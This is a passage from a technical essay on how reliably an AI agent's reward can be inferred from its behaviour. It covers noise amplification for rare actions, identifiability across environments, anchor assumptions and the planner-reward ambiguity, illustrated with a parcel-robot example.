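Suppose the true probability of an action is p and the observer's estimate is off by a small δ. The logarithm changes by about δ/p, so the inferred reward changes by about

δ / (βp)

The inversion now divides by βp instead of H. For the parcel robot with β = 1, an error of one percentage point in p changes the inferred reward by about 0.01 for the office and about 0.08 for the storeroom.

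The frequency of a rare action has a smaller counting error, which helps a little. If a system chooses between two actions n times and takes one of them with probability p, the typical error in that action's observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small error δ in the frequency changes the log-odds by about δ/(p(1 − p)), so the typical error in the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which still grows as the action becomes rarer.

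| Probability of the action | Expected count in 1,000 choices | Typical error in the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 |

Dividing the last column by β gives the error in the value difference. An error of 1.0 in the log-odds means the odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

The bottom row is too optimistic, because δ is no longer small compared with p. If p = 0.001, about 37% of records with 1,000 choices contain no example of the action. For those records the estimate is log 0, so the observer infers an infinite penalty for an action that the agent merely disliked.

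A common fix is to add half an observation to each count. An action that never occurs in 1,000 choices then gets log-odds of −7.6, and one that never occurs in a million gets −14.5. These values depend on the length of the record and the size of the addition. The record only limits the agent's preference on one side. If the agent chose the action with probability above 0.003, fewer than 5% of records with 1,000 choices would lack it. The true log-odds are therefore probably below −5.8, which makes the action worse by at least 5.8/β, with no upper limit on the difference.

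Labelling errors can inflate the inferred reward of a rare action, and more data will not correct this. Suppose the agent takes an action once in 10,000 choices, and the software that labels its actions adds false examples at a rate of one in 1,000. The observed frequency settles at 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, which raises the action's inferred reward by log 11 / β, or about 2.4/β. The same labelling errors would barely affect the inferred reward of an action that the agent takes half the time.

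This is a problem for anyone auditing an AI system, because the most concerning actions are often ones the system almost never takes. A record of ordinary behaviour can be evidence that the system avoids such an action, but it gives a poor estimate of how strongly.

### Distant rewards

Discounting can also make the factor H small. Suppose the robot can leave the parcel at the front desk for a known reward of 1 or carry it to an office k steps away for a reward of 2, with no other choices on the way. The office's reward adds only γᵏ × 2 to the value of setting out. The observer has to divide by γᵏ to recover the office's reward from the robot's choice in the lobby.

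With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 observed choices, the typical error in the office's reward is 0.08 when the office is one step away. When it is 50 steps away, γᵏ is about 0.005 and the error is about 14. Reducing that error to 0.08 would take roughly 33,000 times as many observations.

Watching the robot near the office works far better. A choice between the office and a storeroom next door involves hardly any discounting, so inferring the difference between the two rewards from it amplifies errors in the observed behaviour very little. The quality of an estimate therefore depends on where the observed choices take place as well as how many there are.

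### Why some randomness helps

The formula δ/(βp) contains two opposing effects. A larger β makes a given error in log π matter less, but it also makes the inferior actions rarer. To see how they balance, take a choice between two actions whose values differ by g, and let p be the probability of the better one, so that

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βg))

The *Fisher information* measures how much a single observation reveals about g. It is the average square of the slope of the log-probability of what the observer sees. If the agent takes the better action, that slope is β(1 − p). If it takes the other, the slope is −βp. The average square is therefore

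p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p)

With n independent choices, the standard error of g is about 1/√(nβ²p(1 − p)). The following figures are for a true gap of 1, a known β and 1,000 choices.

| β | Better action chosen | Expected number of worse choices | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 475 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 73% | 269 | 0.07 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 83 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 0.08 |
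| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 | 0.47 |

At β = 0.1, the agent hardly responds to the difference in reward between the two actions, so chance variation hides its preference. At β = 10, it almost never takes the worse action, so there are too few errors to estimate the size of the difference. The agent's choices are most informative about that difference when it takes the worse action about one time in twelve.

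Even 0.47 understates the error at β = 10, because the standard error formula assumes that the record contains at least a few choices of each kind. Here, about 96% of records contain only the better action. For those records, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the observer can say only that the true gap is probably above 0.58.

The best β depends on the gap g, because only the product βg matters. When β = 10, relative accuracy is best for gaps of about 0.24, which can be estimated to within 5% from 1,000 choices. For gaps of 1 or more, little beyond their direction can be inferred from the agent's behaviour. A record from one agent will therefore usually give accurate estimates of the gaps in close decisions but only rough estimates in clear-cut ones.

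The Wiener filter's H and N have counterparts here. A small change in g changes p by βp(1 − p) times as much, so H = βp(1 − p). The noise power N is the variance of the observed frequency, p(1 − p)/n. The ratio H²/N, which controls the Wiener filter, is then nβ²p(1 − p), which equals the information about g in n choices. The comparison with deconvolution therefore holds for small changes around a given reward, but both H and N depend on g, the gap that the observer is trying to find.

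In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) construct decision problems with one state and two actions in which an optimal agent's policy reveals nothing about the reward and a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy reveals it completely. This can happen if the observer knows which action is better but not by how much. An optimal agent always takes the better action, however large the gap, while a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses randomly and takes it more often when the gap is larger.

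They also simulated agents in 20 random decision problems with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. Besides Boltzmann randomness, the agents had flaws such as short-sightedness or undue optimism, and the observer knew the exact flaw. For seven of the eight departures from optimality, there was some setting at which the observer inferred the reward better from 30 steps of the flawed agent's behaviour than from 30 steps of an optimal agent's. Boltzmann randomness worked best at β = 10, which ranked behind only particular amounts of optimism and illusion of control.

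In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues varied how far ahead the driver planned. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who looked three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward gave enough weight to speed. Because this mistake depended on the reward, the observer gained about half of the available information. All of these gains require the observer to have a correct model of the flaw, including the value of β for a Boltzmann agent.

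### How fast can the error shrink?

The calculations so far concern one choice at a time. Belomestny and colleagues derive bounds for a whole policy, estimated from a single long record of N steps. To select among the compatible rewards, they choose the f that minimises the average squared reward, weighting each state and action by how often the agent visits it. This *least-squares reward* is unique for a given policy.

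It is not necessarily the right answer. For the parcel robot with β = 1 and f fixed at 0 after the task ends, the least-squares rewards are as follows.

| Action | True reward | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the parcel at the desk | 1 | −0.34 |
| Carry it into the corridor | 0 | 0.14 |
| Deliver it to the office | 2 | 0.36 |
| Drop it in the storeroom | 0 | −1.64 |

From the lobby, the office is still correctly rated better than the desk by 0.8 in discounted reward. But using the desk, which really earns 1, now looks like something the robot wants to avoid. This happens because the rule selects small rewards, and the robot's true rewards need not be small. Belomestny and colleagues' error bounds all measure the distance to the least-squares reward, so an estimate can satisfy them and still be far from the true reward.

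To estimate f, the observer fits a policy to the record by maximum likelihood, divides the policy's logarithm by β, and then solves for f. With known transitions, solving for f cannot increase the error on average, because it is a projection that removes part of the estimate and the same part of its error. All the amplification comes from the logarithm, as it did for a single choice.

The resulting bound on the average squared error is, up to a constant,

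(1/β²) × (log(1/α) + 2) × (D + Cτ/N)

Here D measures how badly the best policy in the observer's chosen class fits the agent, and more data cannot reduce it. C depends on the size of that class, the desired confidence and some logarithmic factors. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps before the agent's situation no longer depends on where it started. A record of a million steps with a mixing time of 1,000 gives about as much information as 1,000 independent observations.

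The remaining symbol, α, is the minimum probability that every policy in the observer's class must give to every action. The theorem assumes this minimum, which rules out infinite penalties. The bound depends on α only through its logarithm, so lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the factor from 6.6 to 11.2. This increase seems surprisingly small given the effect of rare actions described above.

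This happens because the average weights each error by how often the agent itself visits that state and action. In a two-action choice, an error of δ in p produces squared errors of about δ²/p² in log p and δ²/(1 − p)² in log(1 − p). Weighting these by p and 1 − p and adding them gives δ²/(p(1 − p)). Since δ² is typically p(1 − p)/n, the result is 1/n however rare the action is, because a rare action's large error is offset by its small weight.

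With β = 5, a reward gap of 1 and 1,000 choices, the average error by this measure is about 0.006, while the typical error in the gap itself is 0.08. A bound on the average error is much more useful to someone who wants to imitate the agent than to an auditor interested in what the agent rarely does.

The same paper shows how the error depends on the complexity of the environment. Suppose that d continuous numbers describe each state and that Q varies smoothly with them, with a smoothness of b. (For b = 1, this means roughly that Q has a limited slope.) If the observer fits a suitable neural network, the average squared error shrinks roughly as

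N^(−2b/(2b + d))

With b = 1, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data when d = 1 and about 4,000 times as much when d = 10. Language models and robots with cameras work with far more than ten numbers, so an observer needs strong assumptions about the form of the reward or about which features matter.

Belomestny and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The difficulty comes from the number of different situations in which the observer has to learn the agent's preferences. The lower bound applies even if the observer knows f, so it does not come from ambiguity in the reward. Rare actions do not explain it either, because the difficult cases in the proof are agents that take every action fairly often.

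These results assume that the observer knows β, γ and the transition probabilities, and that the agent follows the maximum causal entropy model exactly. One version of the method relaxes the assumption about transition probabilities by learning what it needs about them from the record. Part of the error bound then contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9 and 100 million at γ = 0.99. The bound is an upper limit for one algorithm, and typical errors may be much smaller, but at such values of γ the guarantee has little practical use unless the record is enormous.

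## What behaviour cannot reveal even when it is observed perfectly

Suppose an observer knows the behavioural model exactly, including β, γ and the transition probabilities, and has watched for long enough to know every action probability. Under maximum causal entropy, the function f in the formula for the compatible rewards is still undetermined:

R(s, a) = f(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s) − γE[f(s′)]

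Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward function a policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function has nk values. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. If the agent always chooses between two actions, its policy supplies only half as many numbers as are needed to determine the reward function.

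The missing numbers correspond to the frequencies at which H is 0, so the observer's estimate of f comes entirely from prior assumptions. Unlike a photograph restored without its finest stripes, which looks wrong immediately, a reward with the wrong f still leads to the correct actions until the environment changes.

### Three changes to a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the ambiguity in terms of changes that turn one reward function into another. We can illustrate these changes using three states for the parcel robot: the lobby, the corridor and a finished state, where nothing more happens and the reward is 0.

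*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If Φ is 1 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the robot's rewards change as follows.

| Action | True reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the parcel at the desk | 1 | 1 |
| Carry it into the corridor | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deliver it to the office | 2 | 1 |
| Drop it in the storeroom | 0 | −1 |

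Entering the corridor now earns an extra 0.9, and leaving it a step later costs 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted back to the lobby, so the two cancel. On a longer route, each later state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the discounted total changes by −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, and no policy gains an advantage over another. Replacing one f with another in the formula above is also potential shaping.

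*Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose the corridor door jams one time in ten and leaves the robot in the lobby. The average reward is 0 if both outcomes have a reward of 0, if getting through has 1 and a jam has −9, or if getting through has −1 and a jam has +9. We therefore can't tell from the robot's choices whether jams are good or bad for it. An outcome that never occurs can have any reward, because it doesn't affect the average.

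*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. For example, the robot's desk could be worth 2 and its office 4.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. They also prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution alone, and that the same is true under maximum causal entropy. Scaling drops out of that list because the observer knows β. (If β is unknown, behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward.)

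A noisy agent's policy does not determine its reward uniquely, but all the rewards compatible with that policy rank policies in the agent's environment the same way, and the STARC distance between any two of them is 0.

### Why an optimal agent reveals less

For both Boltzmann-rational and optimal agents, we can write the reward as

R(s, a) = f(s) − γE[f(s′)] − k(s, a)

Here k is the loss from taking action a instead of the best action in that state, so it is 0 for the best action and positive for the others. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals k through the log-odds of its actions, while an optimal agent reveals only which actions have k = 0. For the optimal agent, the observer can choose any positive k for the other actions, in addition to choosing f.

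Suppose an optimal parcel robot always carries the parcel to the office. The true losses are 0.8 for using the desk and 2 for using the storeroom, and with the true f they make the desk worth 1 and the storeroom worth 0. Losses of 5 and 0.1 fit the robot's behaviour just as well, but with the same f they give rewards of −3.2 for the desk and 1.9 for the storeroom. From the lobby, the storeroom would then be worth 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, more than the desk.

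Skalse and Abate prove that rewards with the same optimal policies can always rank other policies differently, unless the environment has only one state and two actions. In that case, knowing which action is better is enough to rank every policy. They also show that an agent reveals even less if it never takes some of its equally good options. If the desk were worth 1.8, the robot could always carry the parcel onward, and the observer would not know that the desk was just as good.

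These theorems assume unlimited data, so they depend only on whether H is zero or positive, not on how small it is. In practice, as we saw, 1,000 choices by an agent with β = 10 may reveal little more than the direction of a gap.

### The same behaviour now, different behaviour later

The shaped reward in the table explains everything the parcel robot does. Suppose someone now locks the corridor door, so the robot stays in the lobby when it tries to carry the parcel through. With the true reward, an optimal robot that knows about the lock takes the parcel to the desk. With the shaped reward, every attempt at the door earns 0.9, and trying forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. An observer who had inferred the shaped reward would expect the robot to keep trying the door forever.

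The prediction is wrong because the 0.9 is attached to the attempt. If the robot earned it for arriving in the corridor, it would earn nothing at a locked door and the prediction would be right. The records fit both possibilities, because every attempt so far has succeeded. Skalse and Abate cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities. So when only the transitions change, the risk comes from redistributing reward over next states.

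Shaping can lead to wrong predictions when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.3, the office is worth only 0.6 from the lobby, so a robot with the true reward uses the desk. Under the shaped reward, carrying the parcel on is worth 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.2, so we would wrongly predict that the robot sets off for the office.

This weakens the case for using rewards as a transferable description of a task. If the parcel robot's owners install a lift straight to the office, the true reward is still twice as high for the office as for the desk. An observer who gives the lift the shaped reward for an office delivery will think the two destinations are equally good. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is harmless while the inferred reward is used in the environment where the observer learned it, but that nobody can guarantee it will transfer to a new one.

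However, Rawat and Rust point to work by economists showing that important classes of "what if" questions have the same answer under every compatible reward. One such question is what happens when an option is removed. If the office closes, the robot's remaining actions still lead where they did before, so an observer using either the true or the shaped reward would predict that a robot with β = 1 will carry the parcel onward 27% of the time. The observer can predict this only because the robot is noisy. If it were optimal, the observer would first have to know whether the storeroom or the desk was second best.

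### How a second environment removes the free function

Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can settle f. Suppose the agent has the same reward in both environments, but the transition probabilities or the discount factors differ. Each environment gives its own formula for the reward, with its own policy and its own unknown function. Since the reward is the same, we can set the two formulas equal, and R disappears:

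(1/β) log(π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)) = γ₁E₁[f₁(s′)] − γ₂E₂[f₂(s′)] − f₁(s) + f₂(s)

The observer knows everything on the left. The two unknown functions on the right have 2n unknown values in total, and each of the nk state-action pairs gives one linear equation. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine f₁ up to an added constant. Substituting f₁ into the first formula gives the reward, also up to a constant.

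Take the parcel robot with β = 1, and suppose we can observe it at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.5. It carries the parcel on 71% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second, so the log-odds of carrying it on are 0.914 and 0.063. Both actions in the corridor end the task, so the corridor has the same value f in both cases. The reward for carrying on minus the reward for the desk is therefore

0.914 − 0.9f = 0.063 − 0.5f

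which gives f = 0.851/0.4 ≈ 2.13. This is the corridor's true value, and the formula then gives the true rewards of 2 for the office and 0 for the storeroom. The observer also learns that carrying the parcel on earns 1 less than leaving it at the desk.

The lobby's rewards are still not fully determined. The robot never returns to the lobby, so adding 10 to both of its rewards would not change the robot's behaviour at any discount factor. Cao and colleagues' theorem that two discount factors are enough has a further condition, which the parcel robot fails, although the paper's abstract suggests that two are always enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact requirement. In plain terms, however we number the states, unless they all get the same number, the agent's choice of action must sometimes affect the expected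 number of the next state. If we number the lobby 1 and the other states 0, the expected number is always 0, because no action leads to the lobby. A third environment, in which the door sometimes jams and leaves the robot where it started, would supply the missing information.

Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and five actions. Using only the exact policy for a discount factor of γ = 0.95, they found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward from all six random starting points, up to a constant and small numerical errors. The test was about as favourable as possible, because it used exact policies and very different discount factors.

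### When the environments are nearly alike

In the robot's calculation, we divided a difference in log-odds by a difference in discount factors. With a general β, the divisor is β(γ₁ − γ₂), which corresponds to H and is 0 if the second environment is a copy of the first. The errors below are for 1,000 lobby choices in each environment, with β = 1 and γ₁ = 0.9. The corridor's true value is 2.13.

| Second discount factor | Robot carries the parcel on | Typical error in the corridor's value |
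|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 0.97 |
| 0.89 | 71% | 9.9 |

The theorem applies in the last row just as it does in the first, but the estimate there is useless. Reducing its error to 0.11 would take about 8,000 times as many observations. So a second environment turns a factor of 0 into a small number, which leaves the problem of noise amplification.

For larger problems, Cao and colleagues suggest checking the singular values of the equations for f. These are the factors by which a linear system stretches or shrinks different patterns in its input, much as |H| does for frequencies. One of them is always 0, because adding a constant to f changes nothing that matters. The ratio of the largest to the second-smallest shows how badly errors in the estimated policies will distort the worst-affected remaining pattern.

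*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two environments that together satisfy the exact condition for identifying the reward up to a constant. Yet both observed agents are also nearly optimal for the true reward with its sign reversed, so an algorithm that accepts a close fit could return the opposite of the agent's objective. In a new environment, an agent trained on the reversed reward performs badly under the true reward. A yes-or-no test of identifiability is therefore a poor guide to whether an inferred reward is safe to use.

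### What economists assume instead

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually can't move their subjects to another environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history offers little basis for predicting the effect of a lower tax. Researchers estimated what car owners wanted under the high tax, one of the highest in the world, and then simulated their behaviour under other taxes. Economists have to fix f by assumption to do this kind of work.

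Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. This supplies the n missing numbers. If we know that the storeroom is worth 0 and the robot with β = 1 chooses it 12% of the time, the corridor's f must be −log 0.12, or about 2.13. We can then work out that the office's reward is 2 without a second environment. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction that used stopping as the anchor, with a reward of 0.

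They also warn that an anchor is "far from innocuous". Suppose we believe that the storeroom is worth 1 when it is really worth 0. With the desk correctly set at 1, we infer rewards of 3 for the office and −0.9 for carrying the parcel on. These rewards fit the robot's behaviour perfectly at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.5 they imply a 42% chance that it carries the parcel on, when the true figure is 52%. The original data could not have exposed the mistake, because an anchor adds only enough information to find an answer, not to check it.

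Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if a system with more equations than unknowns has a solution. No state-only reward fits the parcel robot's behaviour. Its office and storeroom actions start in the same state and end in the same state, so a state-only reward would make it choose each half the time, but it chooses the office 88% of the time.

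Where the assumption is reasonable, it can help a reward transfer. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. The ant failed completely when its reward came from a method that absorbs the original environment into the reward. It developed a new crawling gait when its reward came from a second method, which learns a separate shaping function alongside the reward. The second method's guarantee holds only if the reward depends on the state alone and transitions are deterministic. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet these conditions, and I expect the same of most tasks given to language models, where how the agent reaches a result often matters too.

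### When the agent's world model is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. The robot facing a locked door knew that the door was locked. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities *rational expectations*, and it allows them to attribute a choice to preferences. If the reward is known, beliefs can be inferred from choices instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the reward and inferred the servers' beliefs about where to serve.

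Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can predict an agent whose beliefs about a new environment are unknown. They simplify the observer's task by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer sees that utility in the data, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

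The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Among them, treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this reading. The other 60% of patients never had the reading before, so the data don't show how either treatment would work on them once they do. A could succeed in 40% to 100% of all patients, and B in 20% to 80%. The AI's past behaviour would be the same whether it had learned a world model in which A is better in the new environment or one in which B is.

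Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out a decision exactly when the worst case for some alternative is better than the best case for that decision. Here the worst case for A is 40% and the best case for B is 80%, so the observer can't rule out B. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out B only if more than two thirds of the original patients had had the reading.

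Data from several environments narrow these ranges. If the agent knows that something about certain variables has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. The same is true if the agent's real utility may differ arbitrarily from the observed one. If the two utilities are closely related, the data still provide some information. When a good observed outcome is at least 90% likely to be good by the AI's own measure, the guaranteed minimum for A's advantage over B falls from −40 to −64 percentage points, where −100 would mean that the data provide no information.

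These limits are separate from the ambiguity in f. Someone who infers a reward from behaviour and uses it to predict choices in a new environment faces both.

### What is easier with an AI agent

Experiments that show how behaviour changes between environments, which Rawat and Rust call a luxury, are often routine with an AI agent. An experimenter can copy the agent, reset it after each run and start it in any state, including states it would rarely reach by itself. The experimenter can also choose environments that make the equations for f well conditioned, instead of relying on whatever variation happened to occur in the past.

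The discount factor is harder to change because it isn't a setting on a trained agent, and training a new agent with a different γ may produce one with a different objective. Randomly interrupting the task can have the same effect as lowering γ. If the parcel robot's task has a 4 in 9 chance of ending as the robot enters the corridor, everything beyond that point counts for 5/9 as much, and the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The robot should then carry the parcel on 52% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. This works only if being interrupted is itself worth 0 to the agent, which is doubtful if the agent might value finishing its task or continuing to run.

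The agent also has to know about the interruptions. Without practice in the new environment, its beliefs may be wrong. Practice would correct them, but if it involves further training, it could also change the reward that the experimenter is trying to measure. The experimenter can avoid retraining a language model by using its instructions to tell it about the change, although the model may not believe or use this information.

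Repeated experiments can at least help detect such problems. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that no single reward may fit both environments. The interruptions give the parcel robot no reason to choose differently once it is in the corridor, so it should still pick the office 88% of the time. If it picks the office only 60% of the time, its reward has changed, its beliefs are wrong, or the behavioural model is wrong.

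## When the agent's rationality is unknown

If a parcel robot picks the office less often than predicted, its reward may differ from the one the observer inferred, or it may turn rewards into choices differently than the observer assumed. Until now the observer has known the behavioural model, including β. Someone auditing a trained agent usually doesn't know the model and has to estimate it from the same records used to infer the reward. Engineers have a similar problem when they try to recover a sharp image from a blurred photograph without a measurement of the blur, a task they call *blind deconvolution*.

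### Blind deconvolution

In the equation Y = HX + n, both H and X are now unknown. Doubling H and halving X leaves HX unchanged, so we can't determine the scale of either from the recording alone. We can also explain any photograph perfectly by assuming that there was no blur and the scene looked exactly as it does in the photograph.

Picking the picture and the blur that are jointly most probable, given a prior about what pictures look like, fails for reasons that *Understanding and evaluating blind deconvolution algorithms* (Levin, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) explains. Under a typical prior, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, with occasional sharp edges. The most probable picture under such a prior is blank, so the joint estimate shrinks the picture towards zero while the blur's weights grow without limit. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 prevents this, but then the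 most probable estimate is usually that there was no blur. Blurring softens edges, which makes a picture less probable under the prior, but it also lowers contrast, which makes the picture more probable. In most photographs the effect on contrast is stronger. When Levin and colleagues compared a photograph with a blurred copy, the copy was more probable under the prior in over 97% of windows of 15 × 15 pixels and in every window of 45 × 45 pixels.

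Levin and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the blur alone and then restore the picture by ordinary deconvolution. For each candidate blur, they add up the probability of the photograph over all possible sharp pictures instead of taking only the best one. "No blur" then loses its advantage, because it is compatible with only one sharp picture, the photograph itself, while a blur that erases fine detail is compatible with many pictures that differ in that detail, and all of them add to its total. They prove that this method recovers the true blur if the picture is large enough and follows the prior. A larger photograph adds unknown pixels but no unknown weights in the blur, so the evidence about the blur keeps growing. They tested this on 1,000 strips of ten pixels, blurred by averaging over five pixels. Joint estimation returned no blur, while the sum over pictures gave the correct width,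 even with a crude Gaussian prior.

With a Gaussian prior the calculation is short. The recording's power at each frequency should average |H|²S + N, so the best estimate is

|H|² = (|Y|² − N) / S

or 0 if this is negative. With S = 1, N = 0.01 and a recorded power of 0.02, H has a size of 0.1, as it did for the echo at 50 hertz. An engineer who believes that S is 4 will get 0.05 from the same recording, so the scale comes entirely from the prior. The formula also leaves the sign of H open, because a negative H applied to a negative of the picture fits equally well. Engineers can rule that out for photographs, since a lens can't give light a negative weight.

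### One policy, many planners

Reward inference has the same ambiguities of scale and sign, and a counterpart to the "no blur" solution. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it using behaviour alone. They write about human preferences, but most of the reasoning applies to any agent. They call the behavioural model a *planner* and assume the observer already knows the agent's policy perfectly.

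Suppose the parcel robot always carries the parcel to the office. Each of these pairs produces exactly that behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises discounted reward | 1 for the desk, 2 for the office, 0 otherwise |
| Minimises discounted reward | −1 for the desk, −2 for the office, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for carrying on, 1 for the office, 0 otherwise |
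| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for carrying on, −1 for the office, 0 otherwise |
| Goes to the office whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |

Every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't exclude any reward. Caution doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy an assistant follows in this state of ignorance, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

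The usual way to choose among too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because a short instruction to run the planner on the reward produces the policy. The last three pairs in the table are hardly more complex than the policy, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. For the greedy planner in the third row, the program assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the robot does. These *degenerate* pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. The greedy one is the counterpart of "no blur", since it describes a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does.

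The remaining premise is that a pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but present it as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so settling on one account adds information that the policy doesn't contain. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simple explanations counts against the reasonable pair.

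The ambiguity of sign doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so a simplicity prior barely distinguishes an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative. This doesn't matter for prediction, because the two pairs produce the same behaviour in every environment. But a developer who trained a competent robot to maximise the reward in the second row would get a robot that takes parcels to the storeroom.

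The conjecture is less convincing for some AI agents than for people. In a single building, the optimal parcel robot's policy consists of two choices, which are shorter to write down than a planning method and four rewards. But if the robot acts sensibly in a million buildings, the shortest description of all its choices may well be the genuine planner and reward. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that description plus instructions for disguising it. If those instructions take 20 bits, a prior that halves with every bit makes the genuine pair about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann disregard such small differences in length because a change of programming language can reverse them. For a large neural network with many mistakes of its own, it is hard to know whether any short planner fits.

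### What could rule out the wrong pairs?

Changing the measure of simplicity does little to exclude the degenerate pairs. If the measure is running time, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the planner that ignores its reward is as fast as the policy itself, and that the greedy pair is nearly as fast if its planner can read the reward's program code instead of querying the policy once for every available action. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone still allows the pair with zero reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but not mixtures that use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

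Observing the agent in more environments doesn't determine its objectives either. Doing so did determine the free function f, but in that calculation the observer knew the planner and assumed that it stayed the same. An arbitrary planner can do anything in each new environment.

Yet people routinely infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough, with data supplying the rest. Their result is therefore compatible with successful reward inference, provided the observer has some knowledge that didn't come from watching the agent.

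The agent's internal workings are another possible source of knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, Bob bets as if his were stronger, and Alice calls. She may want to win money, in which case her program estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, in which case it estimates her chances from Bob's confident betting and calls when they are below 50%. Her action is the same in both cases, but the program that produced it is different.

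Reading the program settles the question only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. The variables in a neural network have no labels, so a researcher has to find out what they represent some other way. Internal evidence can still be valuable, because it can distinguish between pairs that would produce the same behaviour in every situation.

### An unknown β, and a β that varies

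Most work on IRL assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β. This strong normative assumption excludes planners that minimise reward or ignore it, but it does not determine the scale of the reward, because behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward. A robot with β = 1 that values the desk at 1 and the office at 2 acts exactly like one with β = 0.1 that values them at 10 and 20.

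For many purposes, not knowing how rational the agent is doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes the wrong rationality parameter β for a Boltzmann-rational agent still infers a reward that ranks all policies in the agent's environment correctly. They also prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model guaranteed to preserve this ranking. The corresponding results hold for maximum causal entropy.

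To find β itself, the observer needs to know how large the rewards are, just as the engineer needed S. Suppose an agent faces many unrelated choices and its log-odds are typically around 0.5. Then β is about 0.5 if the options typically differ in value by 1, but about 0.25 if they typically differ by 2.

The guarantee about rankings requires β to be the same in every state. Suppose an agent has β = 0.1 in one situation, where its two options differ in value by 10, and β = 1 in another, where they differ by 1. The log-odds of choosing the better option are 1 in both situations, so the agent chooses it 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a constant β will conclude that the differences in value are equal, although one is ten times the other.

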